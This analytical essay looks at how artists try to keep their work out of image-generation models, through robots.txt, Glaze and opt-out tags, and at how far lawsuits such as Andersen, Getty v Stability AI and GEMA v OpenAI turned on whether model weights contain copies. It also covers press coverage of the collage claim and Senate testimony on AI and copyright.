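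The reliable way to remove an artist's work from a model is to train a new one without it, which is expensive. People who downloaded the old weights would still have them. If the training collection was large, the new model might also produce much the same pictures as the old one, as Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest. Retraining would therefore satisfy an artist who objects to a company's using her work, but it might make no noticeable difference to one who wants the imitations to stop.

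This problem is worst for established artists. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that imitators can use pictures collected before Glaze existed. Newer artists have better prospects. More than 40% of the surveyed artists who already had work online expected pictures posted in the next year to make up at least a fifth of their total online. More than 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old style.

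### What artists knew and what they could do

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Of these, 83% had taken some action because of AI, and 71% of that group used Glaze. The 71% figure is probably too high for artists in general, because two of the researchers helped make Glaze and the team recruited people through artists' networks.

Of the 203 artists, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt. The artists also rated their understanding of several terms from 1 to 5. Robots.txt averaged 1.99, and "nearest diffusion tree", a term the researchers had made up, averaged 1.56.

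After reading a one-paragraph explanation, 113 of the 119 basically understood what robots.txt does, and 75% of the group said they were likely to use it. The explanation was rather promotional. It called robots.txt "a quick win" and said that over 90% of artists did not realise they could use it, though 41% of survey respondents had heard of it. It also warned that some companies ignore the file. The 75% is best read as interest in some protection.

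Artists who knew about robots.txt often did not use it. Of the 38 who had heard of it and had a personal website, 27 had not used it there, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

To see how common this was, the researchers examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. Most of the artists used one of a few hosting services, which largely determined what they could do. Carbonmade, a small portfolio host, refused two AI crawlers by default, so all of its artists' sites did. Squarespace offered a simple button, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had used it. Paying Wix customers could edit the file, but none had. The researchers opened a paid Wix account and had trouble working out how to do it.

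### Teaching artists or changing the defaults

These results could suggest that artists need to learn more. The explanation took a minute or two to read, and nearly everyone understood it. An artist who learns which crawlers to refuse can keep her work away from several of the largest companies while staying visible in search engines. If she also learns that Glaze affects only new copies, she won't rely on it to protect pictures that imitators collected years ago.

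Teaching artists about robots.txt can help only those whose hosts let them control it. Squarespace and the paid version of Wix, which do, together hosted about 30% of the artists' sites. Artists with their own servers or smaller hosts may also have had that control, but those on ArtStation, which hosted another fifth of the sites, could not edit the file however much they knew. Some artists on Squarespace may have left the option to refuse AI crawlers unused for reasons other than lack of knowledge. By 2024 only 12–14% of the web's most popular sites fully refused any AI crawler. The owners of those popular sites can afford staff who know how robots.txt works, and some probably allowed the crawlers because they wanted the traffic.

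The other reading is that it is unfair for a system to protect only people with the right skills or the right host. Large publishers could refuse crawlers and then negotiate. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI. OpenAI is unlikely to offer such a deal to an illustrator who refuses GPTBot. Shan described this to Keegan as a "power asymmetry" between individual artists and big companies.

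The measurements support the second reading better, at least about what works. A default protected every artist on Carbonmade, a button protected about one in six on Squarespace, and a file that artists had to edit protected nobody on Wix. These are different groups of artists, and Carbonmade's was small, but the gaps in protection are large. Whether the system is unfair also depends on whether developers have a moral duty to ask before training on public pictures, which crawler tests can't answer. If they do, an artist should not lose protection because she has never heard of robots.txt. If they don't, following robots.txt is a courtesy, and it matters less that some artists can't use it.

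In 2022, ArtStation defended its AI opt-out tag by saying that artists should be free to decide. Alexander Nanitchkov, who made the "No AI" logo, wanted the tag on by default and also worried about the pictures that developers had already collected, according to PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*. KitBash bought the site in August 2026, and within a month the new management announced that it would turn the tag on across the platform, including for existing uploads, as 80 Level reports. Plunkett (2026) writes in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that artists on social media mostly responded with something between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". Both reactions make sense, since the change gave Nanitchkov the default he wanted but could not address the pictures already collected.

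With a default like this, artists who want to donate their work could still do so if the site lets them turn the tag off. Donors, rather than objectors, would then have to learn about the setting, and a donor loses less than an objector by never finding it. But the tag is still only a request, and Liu and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt, not whether developers respect NoAI tags.

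Some artists are leaving platforms instead, which takes no technical skill but means they may lose their audience. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook over fears AI will steal their work* (2026) describes artists who have stopped posting on Meta's sites or are considering it. One of them, the British watercolourist Matty Burnham, found that someone had made AI versions of his paintings and was selling them through fake profiles. He traced one account to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. Neither a robots.txt file nor a new version of Glaze would take those profiles down. Tim O'Brien, a board member of the Society of Illustrators, wants artists to be asked for consent, paid fairly and given accessible ways to challenge unauthorised use. Burnham most urgently needs a way to challenge unauthorised use, and the platforms would have to provide it.

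## Court records: which claims turned on how the models work

A lawsuit lets artists challenge the use of their work without relying on a company's goodwill. Courts have asked how a model works less often than the argument over collages would suggest, even though the company can call experts to dispute the artists' account of the technology. Judges have mostly asked this in cases where the people suing could not rely on the original downloading of their work, either because it happened in another country or because the company being sued had not done it.

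### Three artists and eight claims

In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, accusing them of copying their pictures and of profiting when users of the generators copied them. They also accused the companies of removing signatures and other copyright information, exploiting their names (under two branches of California law) and competing unfairly. They accused DeviantArt alone of breaking its contract with its users. They asked the court to declare that the companies had broken the law.

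The companies asked Judge William Orrick to dismiss the case. At this stage, an American judge decides whether the allegations in a complaint could plausibly amount to a violation of the law. The judge assumes the allegations are true, unless they are bare conclusions or unreasonable inferences, so an artist can get past this stage without having proved anything.

The *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) dismissed most of the claims but allowed the artists to revise nearly all of them. It kept Andersen's claim that Stability AI had infringed her copyright by downloading her pictures and training on them. Stability AI disputed the facts but did not argue that her allegations about training were insufficient.

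Andersen relied on a search for her name on Have I Been Trained to show that her pictures were in the training data. The companies objected that the search returned hundreds of pictures but did not show who had made them. Given that LAION had collected five billion images, the judge thought the search was enough for Andersen to proceed against the company that trained the model, and said the companies could test her evidence later.

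McKernan and Ortiz had similar search results, but they lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the Copyright Office. American law generally requires registration before the owner of an American work can sue. Andersen could sue only over the 16 collections she had registered. This requirement does not depend on how diffusion works or whether anyone asked the artists for permission.

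### What is a "compressed copy"?

Unlike in their claim against Stability AI, the artists offered no facts to show that DeviantArt had collected the pictures or trained the model. DeviantArt sold access to DreamUp, a tool that ran Stable Diffusion. For a copyright claim against DeviantArt, the artists therefore had to identify something infringing in the model or its outputs, so the judge wanted to know how the model worked.

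The judge found the complaint unclear. In some places the lawyers said that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of the training images, and in others they called it "an alternative way of storing a copy" by mathematical methods. He told them to define "compressed copies" and give plausible facts to support the claim. He also told them to say so if they meant that the model contained instructions for reconstructing all or part of a picture. The companies had argued that five billion images could not fit into the program, but he did not rule on that.

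At the hearing, the two sides also disagreed about how much anyone could learn from Stable Diffusion's public code. According to the judge, the artists' lawyers said they needed information that Stability AI had not released. Stability AI answered that only the "weight files" might not be public, that companies such as Midjourney used them to adjust their outputs, and that they were irrelevant to whether the model contained compressed copies. If the judge summarised this correctly, the answer was badly wrong, because Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, and any copies the model contains are in the weights.

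The judge was especially doubtful about the claim that every output is a derivative work. He found it implausible that all the training images were under copyright, and said he was "not convinced" that the claim could succeed unless the outputs resembled the artists' pictures. The artists' lawyers had already conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any training image. One of the earlier cases they cited involved advertisements that were collages, made by altering a photographer's pictures and fusing them with other material, but the photographs were still recognisable. So even if the lawyers had proved the collage claim, they would probably have needed to show that something recognisable survived in the outputs.

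The claims about names failed because the judge found no facts in the complaint showing that the companies had used these three artists' names in advertising. The lawyers had first argued that the artists had rights in their "artistic identities", but later relied on the advertising argument instead. The lawyers also said that these claims did not concern users who typed an artist's name into a prompt, which is the usual way to get an imitation.

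### The revised complaint

The artists' lawyers filed a new complaint on 29 November 2023, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, a list of documents in the case. It added more artists as plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and the company Runway as a defendant. The lawyers now argued that Stable Diffusion was a copy under the American copyright statute, whose definition covers any object from which a machine can reproduce a work. They cited experiments in which Carlini and his colleagues had extracted training images, and attached outputs the lawyers had made using the artists' names and pictures.

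The artists' lawyers inferred from this evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce protected parts of each of the artists' registered works in the training data. That does not follow, because the experiments showed that the model had memorised some heavily duplicated images, most of them photographs, and the outputs the lawyers attached came from version 1.5. An expert could accept all of this evidence and still doubt that either version had memorised a particular comic by Andersen.

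The judge nevertheless let the main copyright claims proceed on 12 August 2024. The lawyer Barry Sookman describes two of them: the "model theory", that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing work, and the "distribution theory", that a company infringes by distributing it. The judge said both depended on whether the artists' works "are contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion". At this stage, it did not matter if the model contained them only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", just as a film is still a film when stored on videotape or disc.

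He also allowed a claim that Stability AI had induced other people to infringe, partly because of Emad Mostaque's boast that a two-gigabyte file could recreate the training images. He had to assume that the allegations were true, so he could give the boast more credit than an engineer would. He deferred the question of whether the model copied "by design", as the artists claimed, or because of a glitch, as Stability AI claimed.

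ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, called the ruling "a very big win" for the artists. It also pointed out that the companies had not asked the judge to dismiss the claims over copies made for training. The artists could therefore win against the companies that had trained a model without the argument about the weights, but they needed it against DeviantArt, which had not trained one.

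Several claims failed again. The judge permanently dismissed the claim over the removal of copyright information because he read the law as covering only identical copies. He also dismissed a claim of unjust enrichment, which was that the companies had benefited from the artists' work without paying for it. Many artists make much the same complaint outside court. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims about the same conduct, so this claim failed, though the judge let the artists try to reformulate it. He allowed a claim against Midjourney over a published list of artists whose styles it could imitate. For that claim, the artists need to show that the list could mislead people into thinking they endorsed the product, which they can do without examining the model's weights.

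The artists filed another version of the complaint in October 2024. The court once planned to start the trial on 8 September 2026, but the case has moved slowly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that in February 2026 the judge postponed the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. At summary judgment a judge can decide claims without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. The artists will then need evidence about what the weights contain, at least for the model and distribution theories. The judge has not yet considered whether training was fair use, which could defeat the claims over training even if the evidence of copying is strong.

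### Getty and the imported model

Getty Images began its British case against Stability AI with much the same complaint as the artists. It said Stability AI had taken millions of its photographs (12 million, according to BusinessCloud) without consent to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped this claim because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK.

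The High Court of Justice gives Getty's reasons for dropping two other claims. Getty dropped its claim that some outputs infringed its copyright because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. It dropped its claim about database rights because that claim depended on the other two dropped claims.

Getty still had a claim about importing the finished model. British law forbids a company to import or distribute an "infringing copy" that the company has reason to know is infringing. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training had involved copying its photographs, that the model's weights were therefore infringing copies, and that people in the UK had downloaded them.

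Stability AI replied that the law covered only physical objects. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. The law, passed in 1988, forbade storing a work "in any medium", and she thought this included the cloud, even though a digital copy at the time had to sit on something like a floppy disk. If only physical objects counted, copyright owners would lose protection whenever people dealt in copies online.

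Smith agreed with Stability AI, however, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Getty relied on an earlier case in which a judge ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held data from a Sony game. Getty took this to mean that an article can be an infringing copy because of how it was made, whatever it contains afterwards. Smith replied that the chip had briefly contained a copy, whereas the model's weights never had. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and called Getty's main argument "entirely misconceived".

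Suppose someone abroad photocopies a thousand novels without permission, counts how often each word appears, and sends the list to London. Making the list involved a thousand infringing copies, but nobody could read any of the novels from it. The list would be an infringing copy under Getty's argument but not under Smith's.

Getty described the technology more accurately than the artists' lawyers had in their first complaint. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its photographs and lost, while the artists' lawyers insisted that the model did contain copies and are still in court. The cases are not fully comparable, because Smith ruled after a trial and the American judge had only to assume that the allegations were true. Still, they suggest that technical accuracy has so far done little to help rights holders.

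Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concludes that the case shows how important it is for rights holders to understand precisely how a model uses their works. The advice is sensible, but Getty seems to have understood this reasonably well, and its main problem was that Stability AI had trained the model outside the UK.

Getty may have conceded too much by agreeing that the weights did not store its photographs. Smith wrote that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", which is broader than the experiments support, since researchers have extracted a small number of training images from Stable Diffusion. In a February 2023 email that Getty used as evidence, a Stability AI employee wrote that models in development could not be released, partly because they were replicating logos and copyrighted artworks. But because both sides agreed about Getty's photographs,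 Smith had no reason to look for exceptions. Her ruling settles what the court should assume about those photographs in this case, and is not a scientific finding about every picture in the training data.

### Watermarks

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Getty and its subsidiary iStock put watermarks on previews of their photographs, and Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a similar mark. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that the judge found some marks identical to iStock's but only one that infringed Getty's. The law firm CMS describes the infringements as "isolated, historic reproductions".

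A model trained on many different pictures with the same grey banner can learn the banner and add it to a picture that is otherwise new. A watermark on a generated photograph is therefore not evidence that the rest of the photograph is a copy. This did not matter for the trade mark claim, because Getty had to show only what people in the UK could see in the outputs and how they would understand it. Smith also reasoned from the watermarks that Stable Diffusion's training data must have included watermarked Getty pictures, an inference that anyone who recognised the logo could have made.

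### Getty's appeal

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the imported model but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on the trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports her view that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" about what an infringing copy is, and that the answer could affect software in general. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

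If Getty wins, the contents of a model's weights will matter much less in British law. A model could be an infringing copy because its developer made it from infringing copies, even if nobody could extract a picture from it. The court would need to know how the developer obtained and used the pictures, which is closer to what most artists complain about.

Even if a model counted as an infringing copy, a company might avoid the import rule by keeping it abroad. In case her ruling on infringing copies was wrong, Smith also considered who would have imported the model. She found that people who download the weights in the UK import them, perhaps in millions of cases. People who use DreamStudio, Stability AI's website, do not, because the model stays on servers in other countries and only the pictures reach the UK. Two customers could therefore make the same picture with the same weights, but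 only the one who downloaded the weights would have imported them.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after Smith's ruling, a court in Munich decided that a model did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In response to simple prompts, ChatGPT produced the lyrics largely unchanged. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

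The Munich Regional Court inferred from the outputs that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, because the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies even though they existed only as numbers spread across the weights, because a copy can be one that people need a machine to read. German law allows developers to copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorisation, because keeping the lyrics in a model goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the users' prompts had been so simple.

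Courts in different countries may diverge, and Adde presents the two rulings as a sign of this, but the rulings conflict less than one would think from the headlines. GEMA showed the Munich court that the model output specific lyrics, whereas Getty had agreed that its photographs were not in the weights. Smith might have found an infringing copy if Getty had proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised a particular photograph, because her objection was that the weights had never contained a copy. The Munich court did not say that a model copies everything in its training data. An illustrator whose picture never comes out of a generator would get little help from either ruling.

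A European case may eventually give more guidance on outputs. An adviser to the European Union's top court thinks Google may be responsible when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow its adviser.

### When weights count as a copy

The Munich court's reasoning resembles a theory that A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, set out in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024). They say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the piece from the model. They argue that such a model is itself a copy of the piece under American copyright law. In their view, the copying happens during training, and outputs that reproduce the work are a result of it. A filter that blocks those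 outputs would leave the copy in the weights.

On this theory, a model can be a copy of one picture but not of another. If the weights encode a studio's famous film still but not the illustrator's pictures of foxes, only the studio can claim that the model is a copy of its work.

One objection is that nobody can see anything in the weights until a user supplies a prompt, so the user helps make the copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a video recorder will copy whatever programme its owner chooses, whereas a generator is much better at producing some works than others because of what its developer trained it on. The size of the prompt also helps answer the objection. A ten-word caption takes up about 60 bytes, far too little to specify the position of every branch in a photograph of a wood. If the model reproduces the branches from the caption, the information must have come from the weights.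 This argument fails if the user uploads the photograph as part of the prompt.

It is harder to say how reliably a picture has to come out. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt may produce a near-copy on one attempt and something else on the next. The weights could then be said to hold a probabilistic copy, meaning that they produce the work with some probability. If the chance of a near-copy on each attempt is *p*, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is

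1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance *p* that the prompt produces the picture is one in 50, a person who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it, and few people would deny that the model contains the picture in some sense. If *p* is one in a million, that person's chance falls to 0.01%. But if a million people each use the prompt once, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get the picture.

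A low value of *p* isn't enough on its own to show that a model contains a picture. A program that gives every pixel a random colour could also produce any picture, with a tiny probability, but nobody would say that it contains the *Mona Lisa*. A better test is to compare the model with one that never trained on the picture. If training raised the probability from practically nothing to one in 50, the weights have kept something of that picture. If both models produce a similar fox in the snow equally often, they probably learned it from other pictures. The court in Munich did not have to choose a threshold, because simple requests were enough to produce the lyrics. A court considering an illustrator's work may have to decide how high the probability must be for the law to call something a copy, which engineers cannot settle by measuring it.

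### How companies obtained the works

Other cases did not depend on what a model contained. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after finding one of his photographs in its dataset. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from a picture agency's website, whose terms forbade automated programs, and compared the picture with its description before adding the link to the dataset. The case did not require Kneschke to show that any generator had trained on the photograph, or LAION to explain how generators work.

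The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because LAION had made the copy for scientific research, which German law allows if the researchers are not pursuing commercial aims. LAION had published its collection free of charge, and it did not matter that companies could use it too. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It also considered whether the agency's terms counted as a valid opt-out. The law requires an opt-out that machines can read, and the court was not persuaded that programs could reliably understand an ordinary sentence on a website in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The relevant technical knowledge was therefore about web crawlers rather than diffusion, and a photographer might have been better off with the right line in a robots.txt file.

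*Bartz v. Anthropic* is an even clearer example, though it concerned books. A group of authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude language models on their work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup assumed, for the sake of argument, that the finished models kept compressed copies of the books, as the authors claimed. He still ruled that the training was fair use, partly because the authors had not complained that Claude gave users copies of their books. The artists' lawyers in California had made the same phrase, "compressed copies", central to their first complaint, but it did not help the authors in this case even when the judge assumed it was true.

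Anthropic got into trouble over where it got its books. It had bought some and scanned them, which the judge thought was fair, but it had downloaded others from pirate libraries and kept them. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, puts the number of pirated books at more than seven million and the settlement at $1.5 billion. The settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office, and paid about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. If Anthropic had bought a copy of each book and trained the same model, the authors would probably have received little more than the royalties on one sale.

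The makers of Stable Diffusion face a similar suit from EVOX Productions, which photographs cars. In July 2026 EVOX sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, saying the LAION data included about 104,000 of its photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the replies that three of the companies filed in October. Stability AI argues that training was fair use, that users, not the company, make the outputs, and that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look", such as a white background and a certain camera height. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model.

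Stability AI also says that EVOX sued too late. American copyright law gives an owner three years to sue, and Stable Diffusion and its training data had been public since October 2022 at the latest. Artists could search the data for their pictures because it was public, and Stability AI can now argue for the same reason that owners should have searched sooner. Midjourney and OpenAI would find that argument harder to make because they did not publish their training data. The court has set a hearing for 11 January 2027 and has not yet ruled on any of this.

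### Losing a case without having been wrong

Andersen and Ortiz both said that Stability AI had taken their pictures without asking, and both had found pictures in the data. In October 2023, Andersen's claim survived in court and Ortiz's did not, because only Andersen had registered her pictures. The different outcomes don't show that Stability AI wronged only Andersen. The registration rule may be a good one, since it tells people who owns what, but it was not designed to identify who has been treated badly.

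Getty's main claim failed for a similar reason. The training had taken place outside the UK, so the court did not have to decide whether it was lawful. DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) quotes a lawyer who complained that the AI company had avoided owners' rights "on a technicality". That is too dismissive of the rule, because countries have good reasons not to apply their copyright laws to the whole world. But the location of the computers gave the photographers no more or less reason to feel wronged. Smith said that the balance between creators and AI companies was of "very real societal importance", but that she could decide only the issues still before her.

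A plaintiff can also win without winning on its main objection. Getty won its claim about a handful of smudged watermarks, which were not what it mainly objected to. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* received a great deal of money because Anthropic had used pirated books, but they lost on training, which many of them cared about more. A developer could obey both rulings and still train on an illustrator's work without asking her.

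Stability AI employees anticipated the moral complaint against Stable Diffusion more than two months before its public release. In a staff chat on 7 June 2022, employees including Mostaque discussed how people would react. One message predicted that once the model seemed to threaten people's livelihoods, they would say "this model was trained on our copyrighted data and we were not compensated". Whether or not the company was legally in the clear, there was "going to be a ton of noise over it". In the passages the judge quoted, nobody predicted that people would call the model a collage.

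Some defeats in court can still bear on artists' moral objections. To decide whether training is fair use, an American judge has to consider why the company copied the work and whether the result harms the market for it. These questions overlap with much of the moral argument about purpose and competition. If a judge found, on good evidence, that a generator does not replace the artists whose work it uses, that would be a reason to doubt the complaint about competition, though not the complaint that nobody asked the artists for permission. A defeat over registration, location or a missed deadline gives no such reason.

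The table lists the fact on which each claim depends, and whether that fact concerns what happens inside the model.

| Case and claim | Fact in dispute | Did the mechanism decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Andersen*: copies made for training | Whether the companies downloaded and trained on registered pictures | No, and the claim is still open |
| *Andersen*: the model as a copy | Whether the weights contain protected parts of the artists' pictures | Probably will, if the judge reaches it |
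| *Getty*: training | Where the training took place | No |
| *Getty*: the imported model | Whether the weights had ever contained a copy | Yes, though both sides agreed on the facts |
| *Getty*: trade marks | What watermarks appeared in the outputs | No |
| *GEMA* | Whether the models had memorised nine songs | Yes, judging from the outputs |
| *Kneschke* | Why LAION downloaded the photograph, and whether there was a valid opt-out | No |
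| *Bartz* | Where Anthropic got the books | No |
| *EVOX* | Who trained the model, when EVOX should have sued, and whether outputs copy more than a "look" | Not decided |

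## How the press and public bodies handled the gap between experts and lay people

Journalists and senators can choose which part of an artist's complaint to take up, unlike judges, who have to rule on the claims that lawyers bring. When three artists sued in January 2023, much of the news coverage seems to have used their lawyers' description of the software. Legislators and officials asked mostly about permission, pay and disclosure, so they had fewer questions about diffusion to settle.

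### The collage claim in the news

The artists' lawyers made the collage claim easy to report. On *Stable Diffusion litigation*, the web page that announced the suit, Butterick (2023) called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". He compared diffusion to MP3 and JPEG, file formats that most readers know, and gave an address for press enquiries. He also complained of AI systems built with "no consent, no credit, and no compensation", which was as quotable as the collage claim and much harder to dispute.

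About a week later, *Artists Attack AI* (2023), a post on the copyright law blog Copyright Lately, complained that thousands of articles had "largely parroted" the collage claim. The post gave no count or examples, so it is weak evidence of how common the error was. But the idea lasted, and in June 2023 Dhar's article *Colonizing Art* still said that Stable Diffusion was putting out altered versions of copyrighted images.

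A newspaper can truthfully report that lawyers call a program a collage tool even if it isn't one. Readers may still believe the lawyers, and a reporter without technical training would have had trouble checking the claim the same day.

Copyright Lately then overcorrected, telling readers that Stable Diffusion took up about five gigabytes and that "None of it includes copies of images." Guadamuz had made the same mistake a few days earlier. Someone who followed the dispute that month could have read that the model contained every picture, and then that it contained none. On 30 January, Carlini and his colleagues posted their extraction study, which found that it contained a few.

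The post acknowledged that Stable Diffusion could produce SpongeBob SquarePants and pieces of Getty's watermark, and attributed this to "overtraining" on images that are all over the internet. Neither output proves memorisation, but both gave the writer reason to doubt that the file held no copies.

A news story could have avoided both errors with one short sentence: "The program does not paste together stored pictures, but it can reproduce some that appeared many times in its training data."

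Copyright Lately was more helpful when it wasn't discussing how the models work. It called the artists' fear for their professions understandable, then explained why the lawsuit might not help, which matters to artists whether or not they believe the generators make collages. At the lawyers' own figure of $1 per image, the three artists would share less than $250 for the 242 works they said the companies had used.

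Some earlier coverage had begun with artists' experiences. In autumn 2022, MIT Technology Review asked Greg Rutkowski what was happening to his name, and Andy Baio asked Hollie Mengert how she felt about a model of her work. Both pieces presented the artists as witnesses to harm. After the lawsuit presented a theory of how diffusion works in artists' names, commentators could more easily treat artists as people to be corrected.

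### Mapping what people read about AI art

A few articles cannot show whether the press covered artists' concerns fairly. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein tried to measure this by computer, and in July 2026 published a version with a rebuilt analysis and new figures. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran 17 Google searches, such as "AI art impact on artists", and collected 125 documents from the first pages of results. These dated from 2013 to 2025 and included news articles, podcasts, legal filings and research papers.
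2. They cut the documents into 1,736 passages of about 250 words.
3. A language model turned each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages similar in wording and subject got similar lists. Another program reduced each list to five numbers, and a third sorted the passages into 20 topics.
4. Two people and four language models read passages from each topic and suggested names for it. The researchers then agreed on the final names.
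5. They took the answers of 252 practising American artists from the survey by Lovato and colleagues and rewrote them as 1,259 short statements, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers." They then found the topic in which each statement belonged.

About 95% of the artists' statements fell under two topics, which the researchers named "AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity" and "AI as Creative Collaborator". Fifteen other topics, with 58% of the passages, had no artists' statements. Three of these were about copyright, authorship and tools for protecting art. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein conclude that the public discussion of artists' rights goes on without artists, a pattern they connect with Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice.

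The method does not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers wrote the statements from fixed templates, so artists who gave the same answer got the same sentence. Three of the five subjects (whether AI threatens art workers, whether it is good for art, and whether developers should disclose training data) had only three possible sentences each. Those nine sentences account for 755 of the 1,259 statements, or 60%. Identical sentences always land in the same topic, so finding them together is not surprising. The significance test compared the result with statements scattered evenly over the 20 topics, which was impossible with so many duplicates.

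The map also seems to sort statements more by phrasing than by meaning. It placed artists who called AI a positive development for art, artists who denied it and artists who were unsure in the same topic, authenticity. It placed the statement that AI threatens art workers in the topic about AI as a collaborator. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein infer that public discussion blurs opposite views, but a simpler explanation is that their language model gave similar numbers to sentences with similar wording. If the model cannot separate "AI is good for art" from "AI is bad for art", we can conclude little from its failure to place any artist in a copyright topic.

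The researchers checked whether style explained the result by adding 750 short sentences from the public documents to the map. These sentences still fell into different topics from the artists' statements. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two groups are spread over the topics in the same way and 1 when they differ as much as possible, fell only from 0.740 to 0.734. Sentence length is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check did not control for the templates' wording. In a better check, 84% of 38 answers that artists had written in their own words landed in the same region as the matching templates. This supports the method to some extent, though 38 survey answers are a small and fairly uniform sample.

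The choice of sources matters too. The searches included one for artists' opinions of DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, and one for AI art exhibitions, so topics about museums and the history of the technology were to be expected. Artists answering a survey in 2023 had little reason to mention either. The study left out Reddit and Twitter, where many artists argue about AI, and Google's ranking favours sources that are already prominent. A topic counted as empty if no survey statement was assigned to it, even if its passages quoted artists. One empty topic is called "Artist Reflections on Technology", and because another search was for interviews with artists, some of its passages presumably did quote them.

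The study's breakdown by topic is simpler and more convincing. Topics about governance and rights made up 7.5% of the passages, while those about the philosophy of creativity made up 38.1%. These shares depend on the topic names, which language models helped to choose, but not on the artists' template sentences. They suggest that someone who searched for AI art would have read much more about whether machines can be creative than about permission. Discussion of pay may be rarer still. Of the 150 sentences that the researchers' program retrieved as being about compensation, only 27 were, although the program may have been bad at finding them.

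### One artist before the Senate

On 12 July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard five witnesses on AI and copyright. They were Karla Ortiz, one of the three artists who had sued; Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy; Matthew Sag, a law professor; and the chief lawyers of Adobe and Universal Music Group. In an update to a campaign petition, *ONE LONE ARTIST Karla Ortiz, bore the weight*, Igelsrud (2023) called Ortiz the first and only visual artist invited into the national conversation about generative AI.

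Brooks told the senators that models learn "much like a person visiting an art gallery" and do not store their training data, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024). Sag also called it a common misconception that training copies the data into the model, but he said only that models "typically" don't copy, and that a badly trained one could produce an infringing "cut and paste" of its training data. Sag's version fits the extraction experiments. Brooks left out the exceptions, though he may not have known about his colleague's February email on replicated artworks.

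At the hearing, Ortiz said that companies had taken almost all of her work, and she asked for "consent, credit, compensation, and transparency". She did not call the generators collage tools, but she did say that the companies had trained their models illegally, though no court had ruled on that.

Ortiz said more about the technology in writing. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (Ortiz, 2023) describes training as extracting "an intricate statistical survey" of the images and captions, which is a fair summary. It also explains why a generator is not a search engine, a point that 13 of the 35 visitors to the Finnish science evening had got wrong. But she wrote that a model "cannot create anything it has not already seen in its training data". That is false of whole pictures, though closer to the truth if she meant that everything in a picture derives in some way from the training data.

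Ortiz also wrote that models "frequently" produce identical or nearly identical copies. She cited the estimate by Somepalli and colleagues that 1.88% of Stable Diffusion's outputs contained copied material, then quoted another artist, Christopher Bretz, who had applied it to the portrait app Lensa. Lensa had about 25 million downloads and gave each user 50 pictures, so 1.88% would be 23.5 million possible copies. However, the estimate came from images generated with training captions rather than the prompts people normally type, and Bretz warned that Lensa's focus on portraits might skew the result. Ortiz did note that the researchers had searched only part of the training data, although she gave the share as under 0.06% when it was under 0.6%.

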